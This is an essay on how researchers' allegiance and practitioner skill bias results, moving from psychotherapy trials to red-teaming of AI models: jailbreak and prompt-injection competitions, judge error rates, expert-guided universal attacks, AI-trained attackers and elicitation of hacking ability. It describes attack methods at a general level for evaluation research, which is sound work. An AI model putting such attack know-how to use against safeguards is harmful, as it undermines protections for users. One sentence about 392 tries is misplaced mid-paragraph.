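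In *Is the allegiance effect an epiphenomenon of true efficacy differences between treatments?*, Munder, Flückiger and colleagues (2012) tested whether allegiance predicts results only because researchers prefer the treatments that work better. If so, allegiance should not predict results when treatments are equally effective. They collected 29 comparisons, from 20 studies, between different versions of trauma-focused therapy for PTSD, which they took to be equally effective. Allegiance, which they scored from the papers, explained 12% of the variance in results.

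The test depends on the assumption that the treatments are equivalent. The results of the 29 comparisons differed little from one another, which supports the assumption. But because the results varied so little, the 12% is a share of a small amount of variation, and allegiance may not have shifted any single result by much. Still, the association persists where true differences between the treatments are small or absent, so those differences cannot easily explain it.

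A narrower version of the objection still holds, which is that two therapies may be equally good in general while each team is better at its own. In 1999 the psychologist Steven Hollon described allegiance as having interest and expertise in one treatment but neither in the other. On this account, the preferred therapy did help patients more in the team's trial, because experts delivered it. But a clinic whose staff were equally competent in both therapies could not use the result to choose between them, and a reader would be wrong to attribute the whole difference to the therapy.

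If allegiance biases results, it should do so most in trials whose design does least to prevent it. Munder, Gerger and colleagues examined this in *Testing the allegiance bias hypothesis* (2011), using 79 comparisons of therapies for depression or PTSD. They scored each comparison on six features, including whether it assigned patients at random, how it assessed outcomes and how many patients each therapist treated. They also scored how well the researchers had conceived each therapy, and whether the two therapies were balanced in their general and specific ingredients.

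The association between allegiance and results was stronger in trials with weaker methods. This is hard to reconcile with the view that researchers merely prefer therapies that work better, since a better therapy should also do better in a well-run trial. Munder and colleagues also found that the preferred therapy tended to be better conceived than the one it was compared with, and that this difference statistically explained some of its advantage.

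Dragioti's analysis of 240 trials did not show the same pattern: ratings of overall study quality made no consistent difference to the association between allegiance and results. But those ratings covered randomisation, blinding and missing data, and a trial can score well on all of them while comparing a carefully developed therapy with a weak one.

A more direct approach compares trials of the same therapies for the same disorder, run by two teams with opposite preferences. If one therapy is truly better, both teams should find it better, but under allegiance bias the winner should change with the team. Zimmerman's 2021 dissertation, *Allegiance Association or Bias?*, which preceded the 2024 article by Zimmerman and Marcus, assembled 19 such pairs of trials. He rated allegiance through web searches rather than inferring it from the paper whose result he wanted to explain.

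The results fitted allegiance bias in 10 of the 19 pairs, including five of the seven he considered strong matches and five of the 12 weak ones. A minority of pairs fitted the true efficacy hypothesis better, so both explanations probably apply to some trials. The main outcome was each team's conclusion about the two therapies, which a preference could have affected through the writing alone, even if the patients' scores were sound.

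There is also one clear counterexample. *Allegiance Bias and Therapist Effects* (Wilson, Wilfley and colleagues, 2011) describes a collaboration between investigators with different allegiances, who tested three treatments for binge eating at several sites. The treatments' relative success did not vary significantly from site to site. A small bias could have escaped notice, because detecting such variation takes many more patients than detecting an overall difference between treatments. But the trial shows that investigators with different preferences can follow a common protocol without producing obviously different results.

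None of these studies randomly assigned preferences to researchers, so something else could explain the association. Leykin and DeRubeis made this case in *Allegiance in Psychotherapy Outcome Research: Separating Association From Bias* (2009). According to Dragioti and colleagues' summary, they argued that an association between allegiance and outcome is not in itself bias, and that the methods for measuring allegiance are weak enough to lead to wrong conclusions. Munder and colleagues, by contrast, concluded from their 2012 test that researchers should regard allegiance as a cause of the outcomes.

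The evidence supports a position between these two. The findings on equivalent therapies, weaker methods and opposed pairs all suggest some real bias, and a preference for effective treatments does not explain them well. But these studies cannot establish how much of the average correlation of 0.26 is due to bias, and the share may be close to zero in a carefully balanced trial.

### How a preference could affect a result

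The case for a causal effect would be stronger if researchers could show how it happens. It may happen through the choice and training of therapists. Leichsenring, Abbass and colleagues (2016), in *Biases in research*, describe a French trial that compared cognitive therapy with supportive therapy for borderline personality disorder. The same therapists, all with diplomas in cognitive behavioural therapy, delivered both. For the trial, they attended three two-day workshops on cognitive therapy but only ten hours of role-play for the supportive therapy.

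It is unclear how common such imbalances are. Of the 39 crossed trials that Falkenström and colleagues reviewed, five reported that therapists had more training in the therapy the researchers preferred, five reported that therapists had more experience with it, and six gave patients more of it. But about two thirds of the trials did not report how much training or experience the therapists had in each therapy.

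Researchers' preferences may also influence treatment through the therapists' own preferences, which only one of the 39 trials measured. Falkenström and colleagues could not test whether researcher allegiance matters less when a trial controls for therapist allegiance, because all six trials that had tried to control for it came from researchers with no preference between the therapies.

Dragioti's analysis of 240 trials provides some indirect evidence for this route. Allegiant trials had odds ratios 1.54 times as large as the others when nobody had checked whether therapists delivered the treatment as intended, and 0.99 times as large when someone had. One explanation is that checks prevent allegiant teams from delivering the therapy unusually well, or other teams from delivering it badly. But the estimate for trials with checks came from only nine of the meta-analyses, and its interval,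 0.62 to 1.56, included the estimate for trials without them. Falkenström and colleagues also doubt that such checks would detect a therapist who follows the manual without enthusiasm.

Researchers can also weaken the comparison treatment, and this route has the best support. Leichsenring and colleagues describe a trial that compared cognitive behavioural and psychodynamic therapy for adolescents with PTSD. The cognitive behavioural therapists received five days of training from Edna Foa, a leading expert on the disorder, while the psychodynamic therapists received two days from one of the study's authors. The psychodynamic therapists were also told not to address the trauma directly, although established psychodynamic treatments for PTSD focus on it. Checking whether these therapists followed their manual would not have revealed the problem, because the manual left out an essential part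 of the therapy. The attack method that was given 392 tries, while its rival was given one, had a similar advantage.

Even a placebo's effect can depend on who runs the study. Leichsenring and colleagues cite a 1983 meta-analysis of self-statement modification, a therapy devised by Donald Meichenbaum in which patients learn to change what they tell themselves. In Meichenbaum's own studies, the therapy did better and the placebo treatments did considerably worse than in other people's studies. Greater skill as a therapist or as a trainer of therapists would explain the therapy's larger effect but not the placebo's smaller one.

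Larger collections of trials support the same conclusion. The 2011 study by Munder and colleagues found that allegiance was linked to results partly through differences in how well researchers had conceived the therapies. In Schünemann's review, only about half of the humanistic therapies met a lenient standard for a genuine treatment, and whether they met it was significantly associated with allegiance.

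An unequal comparison does not always mean that the researchers preferred one therapy, though. Jacobson criticised the manuals in the marital therapy trial as unequal, but Falkenström and colleagues found no sign that its researchers favoured either therapy. That trial was also the only one of the 39 crossed trials to measure therapists' allegiance.

Researchers' preferences can also influence which outcomes they emphasise after treatment has ended. The French trial of cognitive therapy found no significant difference on its main outcome at any point. The researchers also ran 39 tests on secondary outcomes and featured in their conclusions the six that significantly favoured cognitive therapy. If the therapies had been equal and the tests independent, chance would have produced about one such result. Six is more than expected, but the tests were not independent because they used the same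 patients, and the researchers did not correct for running so many.

This example shows how selective emphasis can favour a preferred therapy, but these reviews don't show that allegiant researchers do it more than others. In the 2021 review of therapies for adolescents with borderline personality disorder, six trials had plans published in advance, and in five of them the reported outcomes differed to some extent from the plan. Two of those five had a low risk of allegiance bias, so researchers without a favourite therapy also depart from their plans.

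Finally, researchers may leave an unwelcome result unpublished. *Improving the methodological quality of randomized clinical trials assessing psychotherapy* (2022) raises this possibility for trialists with a strong allegiance, and notes that some also earn money from books, manuals and training courses on the therapy they test. In the schizophrenia meta-analysis, small studies with unfavourable results seemed to be missing, and a standard correction that added 16 hypothetical studies reduced the estimated effect to 0.13 standard deviations. But the correction does not show whose studies are missing, or whether any are, since small studies can differ from large ones for other reasons.

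A direct test would follow trials from the time they are funded and check whether allegiant researchers are more likely than others to leave negative results unpublished. Maddox and Berle report that Yoder and colleagues announced such a study in 2019 but had not published its findings by 2024. The study was designed to measure allegiance from grant applications, before anyone knew the trials' results.

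## Deciding what "matters more" means

Some psychotherapy researchers argue that the therapist matters more than the therapy. A company testing a safety filter may similarly wonder whether its red-teamers matter more than the filter. Before it collects any data, it has to decide which of three questions it is asking:

- Does the practitioner or the technique account for a larger share of the variance in scores?
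- How far do the people involved bias the measured difference between techniques?
- Would the techniques rank in a different order if other people did the work?

Variance shares help a planner decide whether to pay for more red-teamers or for more attempts by the same ones. A reader who doubts a published result needs to know about bias. A company choosing one technique needs to know whether the ranking of techniques would hold.

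The answers can differ widely within one study. If an expert succeeds 20 percentage points more often than a beginner against every filter, the practitioner may account for a large share of the variance. But both people rank the filters the same way, and the comparison is unbiased if they attack every filter equally often. A serious bias can also account for very little of the variance. In the earlier example, the inventor's scoring made her useless filter look 10 percentage points better than no filter. That gap was the entire reported benefit, but it accounts for only about 1% of the variance across individual attempts.

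Some errors matter for one decision but not another. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on using language models to rate language learners' answers, separates errors that change the rank order of the answers from errors that move every score up or down. A rater who is equally strict about every filter will not change which filter looks best. But if a company releases a model only when attacks succeed less than 5% of the time, that rater's strictness could determine whether the model is released.

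A change that fixes the ranking can also introduce a bias. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, studied tests in which AI models judge other AI systems' answers. When judges scored each answer from 0 to 5, some judges favoured particular systems more than other judges did. Adding test questions cannot remove these differences, because each judge's bias carries over from question to question. On MT-Bench, a popular set of questions, Anand estimated that a single current judge could not rank systems with conventional reliability however many questions it scored, but that five judges could do so with 30 questions.

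Anand then had judges pick the better of two answers, one from the system under test and one from a fixed rival. The judges now agreed so closely on the ranking of the systems that one judge was enough. But a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first than when it came second. The median improvement in 53 published comparisons of this type was 7.0 points, so a researcher who always showed the favoured system first could produce a typical "improvement" from position alone. Showing each pair in both orders removes that advantage from the average.

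### How the choice of techniques changes the variance shares

Suppose a company tests several filters. Differences between its red-teamers add a variance of 10 to the scores, and chance adds 85. If the filters are nearly identical, differences between them might add only 1. If the company also tests a model with no protection, that figure might rise to 100.

| Source of variance | Near-identical filters | Unprotected model included |
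|---|---|---|
| Technique | 1 (1%) | 100 (51%) |
| Practitioner | 10 (10%) | 10 (5%) |
| Chance | 85 (89%) | 85 (44%) |

The red-teamers are equally varied in both studies, but they matter ten times as much as the technique in the first and only a tenth as much in the second. The same pattern appears in psychotherapy research, where treatment accounts for far more of the variance when researchers compare therapy with no therapy than when they compare two therapies.

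In Anand's data, the systems in the pairwise test ranged from models released in 2023 to much newer ones. Dropping the 2023 models cut the systems' share of the variance from 33.7% to 19.8% when their answers came first, and from 27.6% to 17.5% when they came second. When judges instead scored answers from 0 to 5, differences between ten leading current models accounted for only 1.9–4.2% of the variance on three of the four sets of questions.

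The practitioner's share also depends on recruitment. A company that hires all its red-teamers from one security firm will probably find that they differ little, and may wrongly conclude that the choice of red-teamer hardly matters. An evaluator who reports a variance share should therefore say which techniques and people it covers, and give the variances themselves. In the invented case, readers could have seen from the practitioners' variance of 10 that the red-teamers had not changed.

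### A dispute over software defect prediction

Machine-learning researchers have already argued about whether people matter more than techniques. In software defect prediction, an algorithm uses records of past bugs to predict which parts of a program are likely to contain more. Researchers have proposed many algorithms and disagree about which works best.

In *Researcher Bias* (2014), Shepperd, Bowes and Hall pooled 600 results from 42 studies to find out why the results varied so much. They converted each result to a correlation between predicted and actual defects, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing. The average was 0.31. For each result, they recorded the algorithm type, the dataset, the research group and the kind of code measurements the algorithm used, such as file size or how often programmers had changed the file. They counted researchers linked by a chain of co-authorship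 as one group, which gave 23 groups.

Shepperd and colleagues concluded that "it matters more who does the work than what is done." In their analysis, the research group accounted for 31% of the variance in scores and the algorithm for 1.3%. The dataset accounted for 11.2%, the code measurements accounted for 5.2%, and 43.6% remained unexplained.

They suggested two reasons. Groups may differ in expertise, particularly if each knows its favourite algorithm better than the others, and researchers may be biased. Despite the paper's title, they measured neither expertise nor preference. The 31% covers everything that members of a group tend to do alike, including how they prepare data, so it is not an estimate of allegiance bias. Part of it may also have come from the datasets, because each group chose its own.

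Tantithamthavorn, McIntosh and colleagues (2016) raised this last objection in *Comments on "Researcher Bias"*. Thirteen of the 23 groups had used only one family of datasets, and nine of those had used only a NASA dataset that offered a single kind of code measurement. A group that always works with an easy dataset will get high scores whatever its skill, and an analyst may attribute those scores to the group rather than the dataset.

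Tantithamthavorn and colleagues held the dataset constant by re-analysing only the 126 results from Eclipse, a programming tool. Research groups and code measurements still overlapped too much to include in one analysis, so the team ran two. In the first, the research group accounted for 12.7% of the variance and the algorithm for 12.2%. In the second, which fitted the data better, the code measurements accounted for 23.5% and the algorithm for 11.3%. (These percentages exclude variance due to the other factors in the analysis, so they are higher than ordinary variance shares.) The team concluded that the apparent effect of the research group came more from researchers' habit of reusing the same datasets and measurements than from the group itself.

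Shepperd, Hall and Bowes (2017), in *Authors' Reply to "Comments on 'Researcher Bias'"*, objected that the Eclipse results made up only 21% of the data and came from seven groups. When they put all three factors into one analysis of those results, the group's share was 3.6%. They then analysed the 351 results from NASA datasets, which came from 14 groups and all used the same kind of code measurement. In that analysis, the group's share was 21.2% and the algorithm's was 4.9%.

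| Results analysed | Number | Research group | Algorithm | Code measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All datasets | 600 | 31.0% | 1.3% | 5.2% |
| Eclipse only | 126 | 3.6% | 2.4% | 17.8% |
| NASA only | 351 | 21.2% | 4.9% | Same for all |

*Bayesian Meta-Analysis of Software Defect Prediction With Machine Learning* (Mohammadi, Di Nucci and Tamburri, 2023) is the latest re-analysis of the data. Using different statistical methods, it found that the code measurements had the most influence, followed by the research group.

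The research group is at least as important as the algorithm in all of these analyses, but the difference ranges from almost nothing to more than twentyfold. The NASA result is the best evidence that the group matters in its own right, because it covers more groups and cannot be explained by the overlap between research group and code measurements. However, groups may still have used different datasets within the NASA family.

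The two sides also disagree about which effects to attribute to a research group. In their reply, Shepperd and colleagues accept that the group is probably a proxy for other factors, but argue that researchers control many of these and should worry about them. That is reasonable when asking whether another group would get the same score with the same algorithm. But a reader who wants to know whether skill or preference distorted a comparison needs an analysis that first removes the dataset's contribution.

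The interaction between research group and algorithm accounted for more of the variance than the algorithm alone, at 6.6% in the full data and 7.8% in the NASA results. An interaction can pick up more chance variation because it involves more combinations, but in the full data its share is still several times the algorithm's after adjusting for this. How much one algorithm outperformed another therefore varied more between groups than the algorithms differed on average, so a team choosing an algorithm could not safely rely on another group's ranking.

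Poor reporting makes such disputes hard to settle, because any choice researchers do not report becomes part of the group's effect. For *An Audit of Machine Learning Experiments on Software Defect Prediction* (2026), Destefanis, Yousefi and colleagues checked a random sample of 101 papers from 2019 to 2023 and found 427 problems of design or reporting. Only one paper had none, and almost half gave too little information for others to reproduce the work easily. Shepperd co-wrote the audit, so it does not come from a neutral team.

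### Why the order of the analysis changed the answer

Shepperd and colleagues divided up the variance by adding one factor at a time. The analyst credits the first factor with all the variance it can account for, including any it shares with later factors, and credits each later factor only with what is left. The order can change the results when the factors are related, and here they overlapped heavily.

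The published figures are enough to work out how much this mattered. Taken alone, the research group accounts for 31.01% of the variance and the dataset for 31.00%. Together they account for 42.2% rather than 62%, so they share about 20 percentage points. Whichever factor is entered first is credited with all of that shared variance.

| | Group first | Dataset first |
|---|---|---|
| Research group | 31.0% | 11.2% |
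| Dataset | 11.2% | 31.0% |
| Both together | 42.2% | 42.2% |

Shepperd and colleagues started, as is usual, with the factor that explains the most variance on its own, so the group went first by a lead of one hundredth of a percentage point. Tantithamthavorn and colleagues tried all 24 possible orders of the four factors on a thousand random resamples of the data, and found that the group and the dataset each tended to look more important when entered earlier. In their reply, Shepperd and colleagues concede that the order determines which factor is credited with the shared variance.

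The algorithm's share also depends on the order in which the factors are entered. It accounts for 8.2% of the variance alone but only 1.3% after the other three factors. The well-known contrast between 31% and 1.3% therefore compares the highest figure for the group with a much lower one for the algorithm. When each is considered alone, the group's share is still about four times the algorithm's.

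No order is correct, because the data do not show which factor produced the shared 20 points. An analyst can only report both figures or collect data in which the factors do not overlap. The same problem would arise in a pooled analysis of red-teaming studies if each team used its own prompts and judge. The order would not matter if every team tested every filter equally often with the same prompts.

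### When the average attacker is the wrong measure

Variance shares and rankings are usually calculated from average scores. Averages work well for misuse by many ordinary people, where total harm grows with the number of successes, but they are a poor measure of security against a determined attacker, who may need to succeed only once and can then share the method.

Suppose a company has 20 red-teamers. Eighteen succeed on 2% of their attempts and two succeed on 30%. The mean is 4.8%, but none of them succeeds at that rate. If the company picks five of the 20 at random, there is a 55% chance that it gets neither strong attacker, in which case it will report a rate of about 2%. With one strong attacker the expected rate is 7.6%, and with both it is 13.2%. The company would have to pick 14 of the 20 to have at least a 90% chance of including a strong attacker.

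The average can also make an ineffective defence look good. A filter that completely stopped the 18 weaker red-teamers but did nothing against the two most dangerous would cut the mean from 4.8% to 3%, a drop of more than a third.

An evaluator interested in the strongest attack could report the best red-teamer's success rate, or the share of harmful requests that at least one red-teamer got the model to answer. The 20 people have an average success rate of 4.8%, and the best person's rate is 30%. If each person tries each request once and their successes are independent, at least one person succeeds on 66% of requests. This share would usually be lower in practice because some requests are easier than others, so successes are not fully independent.

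The best score in a group also tends to be partly luck. If all 20 red-teamers had a true success rate of 5% and made 20 attempts each, the top scorer would reach 15% or more about four times in five. An evaluator should therefore identify the strongest red-teamer with one set of attempts and measure that person's success with another, much as Wampold and Brown did with therapists' earlier and later patients. Chouldechova and colleagues similarly distinguish the best automated attack's success rate on the requests used to develop it from its success rate on new requests.

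### When two attack success rates are comparable

Chouldechova and colleagues set out two conditions that together justify comparing attack success rates. The first, conceptual coherence, requires the rates to estimate quantities that can be meaningfully compared. The second, measurement validity, requires each rate to measure its quantity accurately.

To check coherence, evaluators have to specify what counts as a harmful answer, which harmful requests the test should represent, and the conditions of the attack, such as the attacker's information and resources. The attacker's skill arguably belongs among these conditions. A success rate from crowdworkers and one from security specialists measure different threats, even when both groups attack the same model and get the same number of tries.

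Published comparisons often mishandle the number of tries, as in the one that compared 392 answers with one. To find out how much repetition alone can achieve, Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 undisguised requests to Llama 2 7B Chat, an open model from Meta. They sampled 50 answers to each request, at a setting that makes answers more random, and got at least one harmful answer to 83% of the requests. In an earlier study by Chu and colleagues, the best of 17 attack methods reached 88% on this model with about 50 tries, and many of the others stayed below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that some elaborate attacks do no better than repeating an undisguised request.

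Measurement validity can fail because of the requests themselves. Some of those 160 requests were hardly harmful, such as one that asked how paid subscriptions to adult websites work. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten about political activities against OpenAI's usage policy. Answering would clearly break the policy in one case, be borderline in seven and clearly be allowed in two. A high success rate on such requests is poor evidence that a model is unsafe. It is also weak evidence that a model is more vulnerable on politics than on crime, because the requests in one category may be easier to answer.

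Errors in judging are harder to spot. The expected attack success rate depends on both of the judge's error rates:

measured rate = (share of harmful answers caught × true rate) + (share of harmless answers wrongly flagged × (1 − true rate))

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models both produce harmful answers 50% of the time and the judge is right about 80% of each model's answers. The judge catches 76% of the first model's harmful answers and wrongly flags 16% of its harmless ones, which gives a measured harm rate of 46%. For the second model, it catches 90% of the harmful answers and wrongly flags 30% of the harmless ones, which gives a rate of 60%. The second model looks less safe only because the judge makes different mistakes about it. Using the same judge for both models and checking that its overall accuracy is equal does not prevent this.

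Changing the judge can reverse a ranking. Chouldechova and colleagues cite an attack by Andriushchenko and colleagues on two older Anthropic models. Under a judge that applied fixed rules, the attack succeeded 24% of the time against Claude Haiku and 40% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When ChatGPT judged, the figures were 64% and 36%. Without knowing which judge was more accurate on each model, a reader cannot tell which model resisted the attack better. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluators report the judge's performance separately for each target model and, where relevant, each attack method, and correct the success rates statistically when the judge's errors differ significantly.

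## How much red-teamers and their instructions change the results

Two red-teamers can attack the same model and get different success rates even if a perfect judge scores them both. Most of the evidence on the size of this practitioner effect comes from studies designed to measure something else.

### The nearest thing to a crossed design

The 2022 study by Ganguli and colleagues comes closest to a crossed design. Its 324 crowdworkers made 38,961 red-teaming attempts on twelve versions of a language model. There were three model sizes, each tested with no safety technique and with each of three techniques. The simplest technique, prompting, showed the model examples of a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. Rejection sampling generated 16 answers and kept the two that a scoring model rated least harmful. The third technique, reinforcement learning, used the same scoring model.

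Rejection sampling made the model hardest to attack, while prompting made little difference. Reinforcement learning worked better in larger models and matched rejection sampling in the largest, according to the scoring model's ratings. The crowdworkers' ratings of their own success showed no clear trend with model size.

About 50 crowdworkers made about 80% of the attempts, or about 620 each, while the other 270 or so averaged fewer than 30. The crowdworkers also differed clearly in skill, which the researchers measured using the scoring model's harmfulness ratings of the answers each person obtained. Some of this difference may have been due to effort. Most crowdworkers earned a fixed sum for every five conversations, and some reused one template many times with a few words changed.

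Since different people attacked different versions, an unlucky allocation of strong attackers could have distorted the comparison of techniques. Ganguli and colleagues checked this with a mixed model, a close relative of the multilevel models that psychotherapy researchers use for therapists:

score = average for the model version + effect of how harmful the attacker's stated plan was + effect of the recruitment website + *u* + *e*

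The term *u* is a separate constant, or intercept, for each red-teamer, as it was for each therapist, and *e* is again the remainder. If strong attackers spent more time on one version, *u* accounts for their skill, so that version no longer looks weaker than it is. The main results held after this adjustment, so the ranking of the safety techniques probably did not depend on who attacked which version.

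The analysis gave each person one intercept, so it treated a good red-teamer as better by the same amount against every technique. It therefore could not detect an interaction, such as a group of people who were unusually good at defeating rejection sampling.

It also did not account for practice. The scoring model behind rejection sampling and reinforcement learning was trained on attacks on the largest prompted version, so Anthropic must have collected at least some of those attacks first. Crowdworkers who had taken part from the start would have been more experienced by the time they attacked models that used the two later techniques. If practice helped them, rejection sampling was even more effective than it appeared.

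Ganguli and colleagues plotted each red-teamer's estimated skill but did not publish how much of the variance in results came from differences between red-teamers. Their released data include an anonymous code for the person who made each attempt, so another team could calculate this share.

The answer would depend on how that team measured success. For the 1,000 conversations that were also rated by three reviewers each, agreement among the attacker and the reviewers was 0.32 on Fleiss's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the five-point scale to success or failure, and to 0.55 when they also left out the attacker's own rating. A crowdworker's high self-ratings may therefore reflect generous scoring rather than skill at attacking.

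The crowdworkers also missed some weaknesses. In informal tests, Anthropic's researchers found types of successful attack that do not appear in the released data. No crowdworker tried to obtain malicious code, although the models had learned some programming. Adding more crowdworkers of the same kind might not have filled these gaps.

### When a few people do most of the attacking

Activity was even more concentrated in a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to hijack AI agents built on 13 models. The organisers hid the models' names. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

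The top 50 participants accounted for about 88% of both the attempts and the successes. If the same people headed both lists, they succeeded about as often per attempt as everyone else, and had most of the successes because they made more attempts. This concentration alone is therefore not evidence that people differ in skill. Individuals do seem to have mattered in other ways, however. For example, one participant wrote 63 nearly identical successful attacks that together worked on nine of the models.

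Dziemian and colleagues accept that a few skilled attackers may have influenced the results disproportionately, but argue that the ranking still reflects the models. Most models faced between 130 and 160 different attackers, attacks did not clearly succeed more often against models that faced more attackers, and the ranking stayed largely stable as the competition went on.

The number of people who attacked a model is weak evidence of how hard it was tested, because participants could switch models whenever they liked. Two models could each have faced 140 people while the ten best attackers concentrated on only one.

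Replaying 2,679 successful attacks on every model gives a more convincing comparison, because all the models faced the same attacks. Claude Opus 4.5 was again the most robust, with 2.5% of the attacks succeeding. But Gemini 2.5 Pro, by far the most vulnerable model in the competition, did better than two others. The attacks worked on it 45% of the time, compared with 51% for Amazon's Nova 1 Premier and 53% for Alibaba's Qwen3 VL. The broad ranking stayed the same, but a company deciding between the weaker models could have chosen differently.

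### How much expertise adds

In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) at the research organisation FAR.AI measured what expert guidance adds to an attack. They assembled 67 building blocks for attacks, then tested four models with 1,000 random combinations and 500 expert-guided ones. They counted an attack as "universal" if it succeeded on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five areas, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks.

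| Target model | Universal attacks, random | Universal attacks, expert-guided |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 of 1,000 (6.3%) | 385 of 500 (77%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 of 1,000 (1.8%) | 231 of 500 (46%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 of 1,000 | 0 of 500 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 of 1,000 | 0 of 500 |

Expert guidance made universal attacks about 12 times as common against Grok and 26 times as common against Gemini, but it didn't change the order of the models. The experts mostly exploited the same weaknesses as the random search. Across the ten combinations of the two vulnerable models and the five areas, the experts' success rates and those of the random search had a rank correlation of 0.93. The random search was therefore enough to identify the weaker model, but it greatly understated how weak that model was.

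These figures probably overstate the gap between experts and beginners, because even beginners do not choose attacks at random. Timm and colleagues excluded attacks that adapt to the target's answers, so a skilled person who was free to adapt might still have broken the two models that resisted every attack tested.

The gap between red-teamers also depends on how hard the target is. Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess (2025), in *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls*, analysed a ten-day contest in which participants tried to defeat the protections of 11 AI systems. Of the 217 who defeated at least one, about 98% solved the introductory task but only 34% solved the last. An evaluator who used only the introductory task would have concluded that red-teamers barely differed.

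Of the 124 participants who solved at least ten tasks, 73 solved the last one, compared with one of the 46 others who tried it. That comparison is partly circular, because the last task counted towards the ten. The contest also did not record whether participants were professionals or beginners, so the results show that performance varied widely but not why.

In *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026) studied how experience related to performance among 41 people who used an AI assistant to solve security puzzles in a 24-hour contest. The participants were attacking software, not the AI model itself. Those who reported high expertise in both security contests and AI generally scored highest. Some people with little contest knowledge but much AI experience also did well, while people with moderate contest knowledge and little AI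 experience solved few puzzles.

This may not show that skill with AI can partly replace knowledge of security, because Tang and colleagues measured AI expertise by how many security challenges a person had already solved with AI. Their "AI experts" had therefore also shown some ability in security. The groups were also small, with only three contest experts and nine AI experts. A firmer estimate would require experts and beginners to attack the same models with the same time and tools, which none of these studies arranged.

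### Skill in drawing out a model's abilities

Some safety evaluations test whether a model could do something dangerous, such as break into a computer system. In these evaluations, the practitioner has to get the best possible performance from the model, a skill called elicitation. Poor elicitation makes the model look safer than it is.

Petrov and Volkov (2025), in *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, give examples of how large the error can be. Researchers at Meta reported that AI models succeeded on 5% of one type of hacking task, and a Google team later raised this to 100% with straightforward changes to the software around the model. On a different set of tasks, the published success rate for GPT-4o was at most 40%, but a team that included Petrov and Volkov reached 92% with the same model after five weeks. Both are cases where later teams found large improvements,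 so they do not show how far a typical evaluation falls short.

Petrov and Volkov, who work at Palisade Research, then invited outside teams to enter AI agents in two hacking contests in March 2025. For the first, they used their own agent's earlier performance to choose 20 challenges, expecting AI to solve about half. The seven competing agents solved between 14 and 19. One team had spent about 500 hours developing its agent and another had spent 17, yet both agents solved 19, so the challenges were too easy to separate the best entrants.

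The second contest was harder. The agent from the 500-hour team solved 20 of 62 challenges, while Palisade's three agents solved five, three and two. An evaluator who had only Palisade's best agent would have reported a success rate of 8% instead of 32%. Much of this gap arose because about two thirds of the challenges required the agent to interact with another machine, which Palisade had not designed its software to do. The entrants also built their agents as they liked, so differences between the underlying models may have contributed.

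Tang and colleagues tested four agent designs with each of three Claude models on the same 17 puzzles to separate the model's effect from that of the software around it. The designs performed very differently with the stronger models but about equally badly with weaker ones, so the effect of elicitation depended on the model. A clumsy agent design makes little difference when the model can do almost nothing, but it can lead evaluators to greatly underestimate a capable model.

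The best of the 12 combinations earned 4,900 of 7,700 points, enough for second place in the human contest, and cost $96.32 in model fees. The human teams also had AI help, but Tang and colleagues found that vague requests and missing context often limited their progress. The agents avoided this problem because they wrote their own prompts. The researchers picked the best of the 12 results after the event, so the top score may be partly due to luck.

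### AI red-teamers compared with people

OpenAI trained a model, GPT-Red, specifically to attack other models. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) compared it with human red-teamers on scenarios from the Gray Swan competition, with GPT-5.1 as the target. GPT-5.5, a general-purpose model, roughly matched the human average when it wrote a single attack without testing it first, and did better when it could test attacks on the target and revise them. GPT-Red, which could also test and revise, had the highest success rate and substantially outperformed the human red-teamers.

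Wallace and colleagues caution that this does not make GPT-Red better than human red-teamers in general, because people may think of situations or types of attack that it would not consider. The comparison did not test that ability, because it gave GPT-Red the situation, the goal and the place to insert the attack. Anthropic's researchers had shown more of this ability than their crowdworkers, finding types of attack that the crowdworkers had missed.

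The comparison also used the average human success rate, which could be far below that of the strongest participants. GPT-Red's tool for testing attacks can return the probabilities the target assigned to each piece of text, which competition participants did not see.

As with human red-teamers, differences in skill among AI red-teamers show mainly on hard tasks. OpenAI gave GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 the same ten data-theft tasks and ran each attacker three times. They made similar progress on the easier tasks, but GPT-5.5 stalled on the harder ones while GPT-Red kept succeeding. Reports of attack success rates from automated red-teaming should therefore name the attacking model, just as reports of human results should describe the people involved.

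AI attackers have a major advantage for research because they can attack every target under identical conditions, without getting tired or remembering the previous target. This makes a crossed design easy to arrange. OpenAI used GPT-Red this way on its models from GPT-5.3 onwards, and GPT-Red's success rate fell to below 4% against GPT-5.6.

But OpenAI had also used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. A model may resist an attacker it has trained against better than it resists others, so the low figure may not apply to other attackers. OpenAI also replayed the human attacks from the Gray Swan competition, and none truly succeeded against GPT-5.6. However, the red-teamers had written those attacks for older models and had no chance to revise them.

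### What changes when only the instructions change

Feffer and colleagues tested how much an AI attacker's success depends on the instructions that people write for it. They started with five instruction templates that organisations had written for human red-teamers, including the one Anthropic gave its crowdworkers in 2022. An AI model rewrote each template for three risk domains (physical harm, psychological harm and loss of autonomy) at three levels of detail, producing 45 instruction sets.

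The same AI model then wrote 100 attacks for each instruction set, and the researchers tried each attack on five target models. This gave 22,500 attempts, of which 20,812 produced usable data. Another AI model judged whether each attempt had succeeded.

About 17% of the attempts succeeded. The rate was 21.7% for templates with examples and 14.4% for those without. It was 15.1% for templates that defined harm and 18.7% for those that did not. The rate was 18.0% for short instructions, 14.9% for medium-length ones and 19.2% for long ones.

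Feffer and colleagues compared these influences with that of the target model by fitting a mixed model with random effects for the target model, the risk domain and the template. The variances are in log-odds, which suit yes-or-no outcomes. The last column converts them to success rates, starting from an average of 17%.

| Factor | Number compared | Variance | Success rate one standard deviation above average |
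|---|---|---|---|
| Target model | 5 | 0.074 | 21% |
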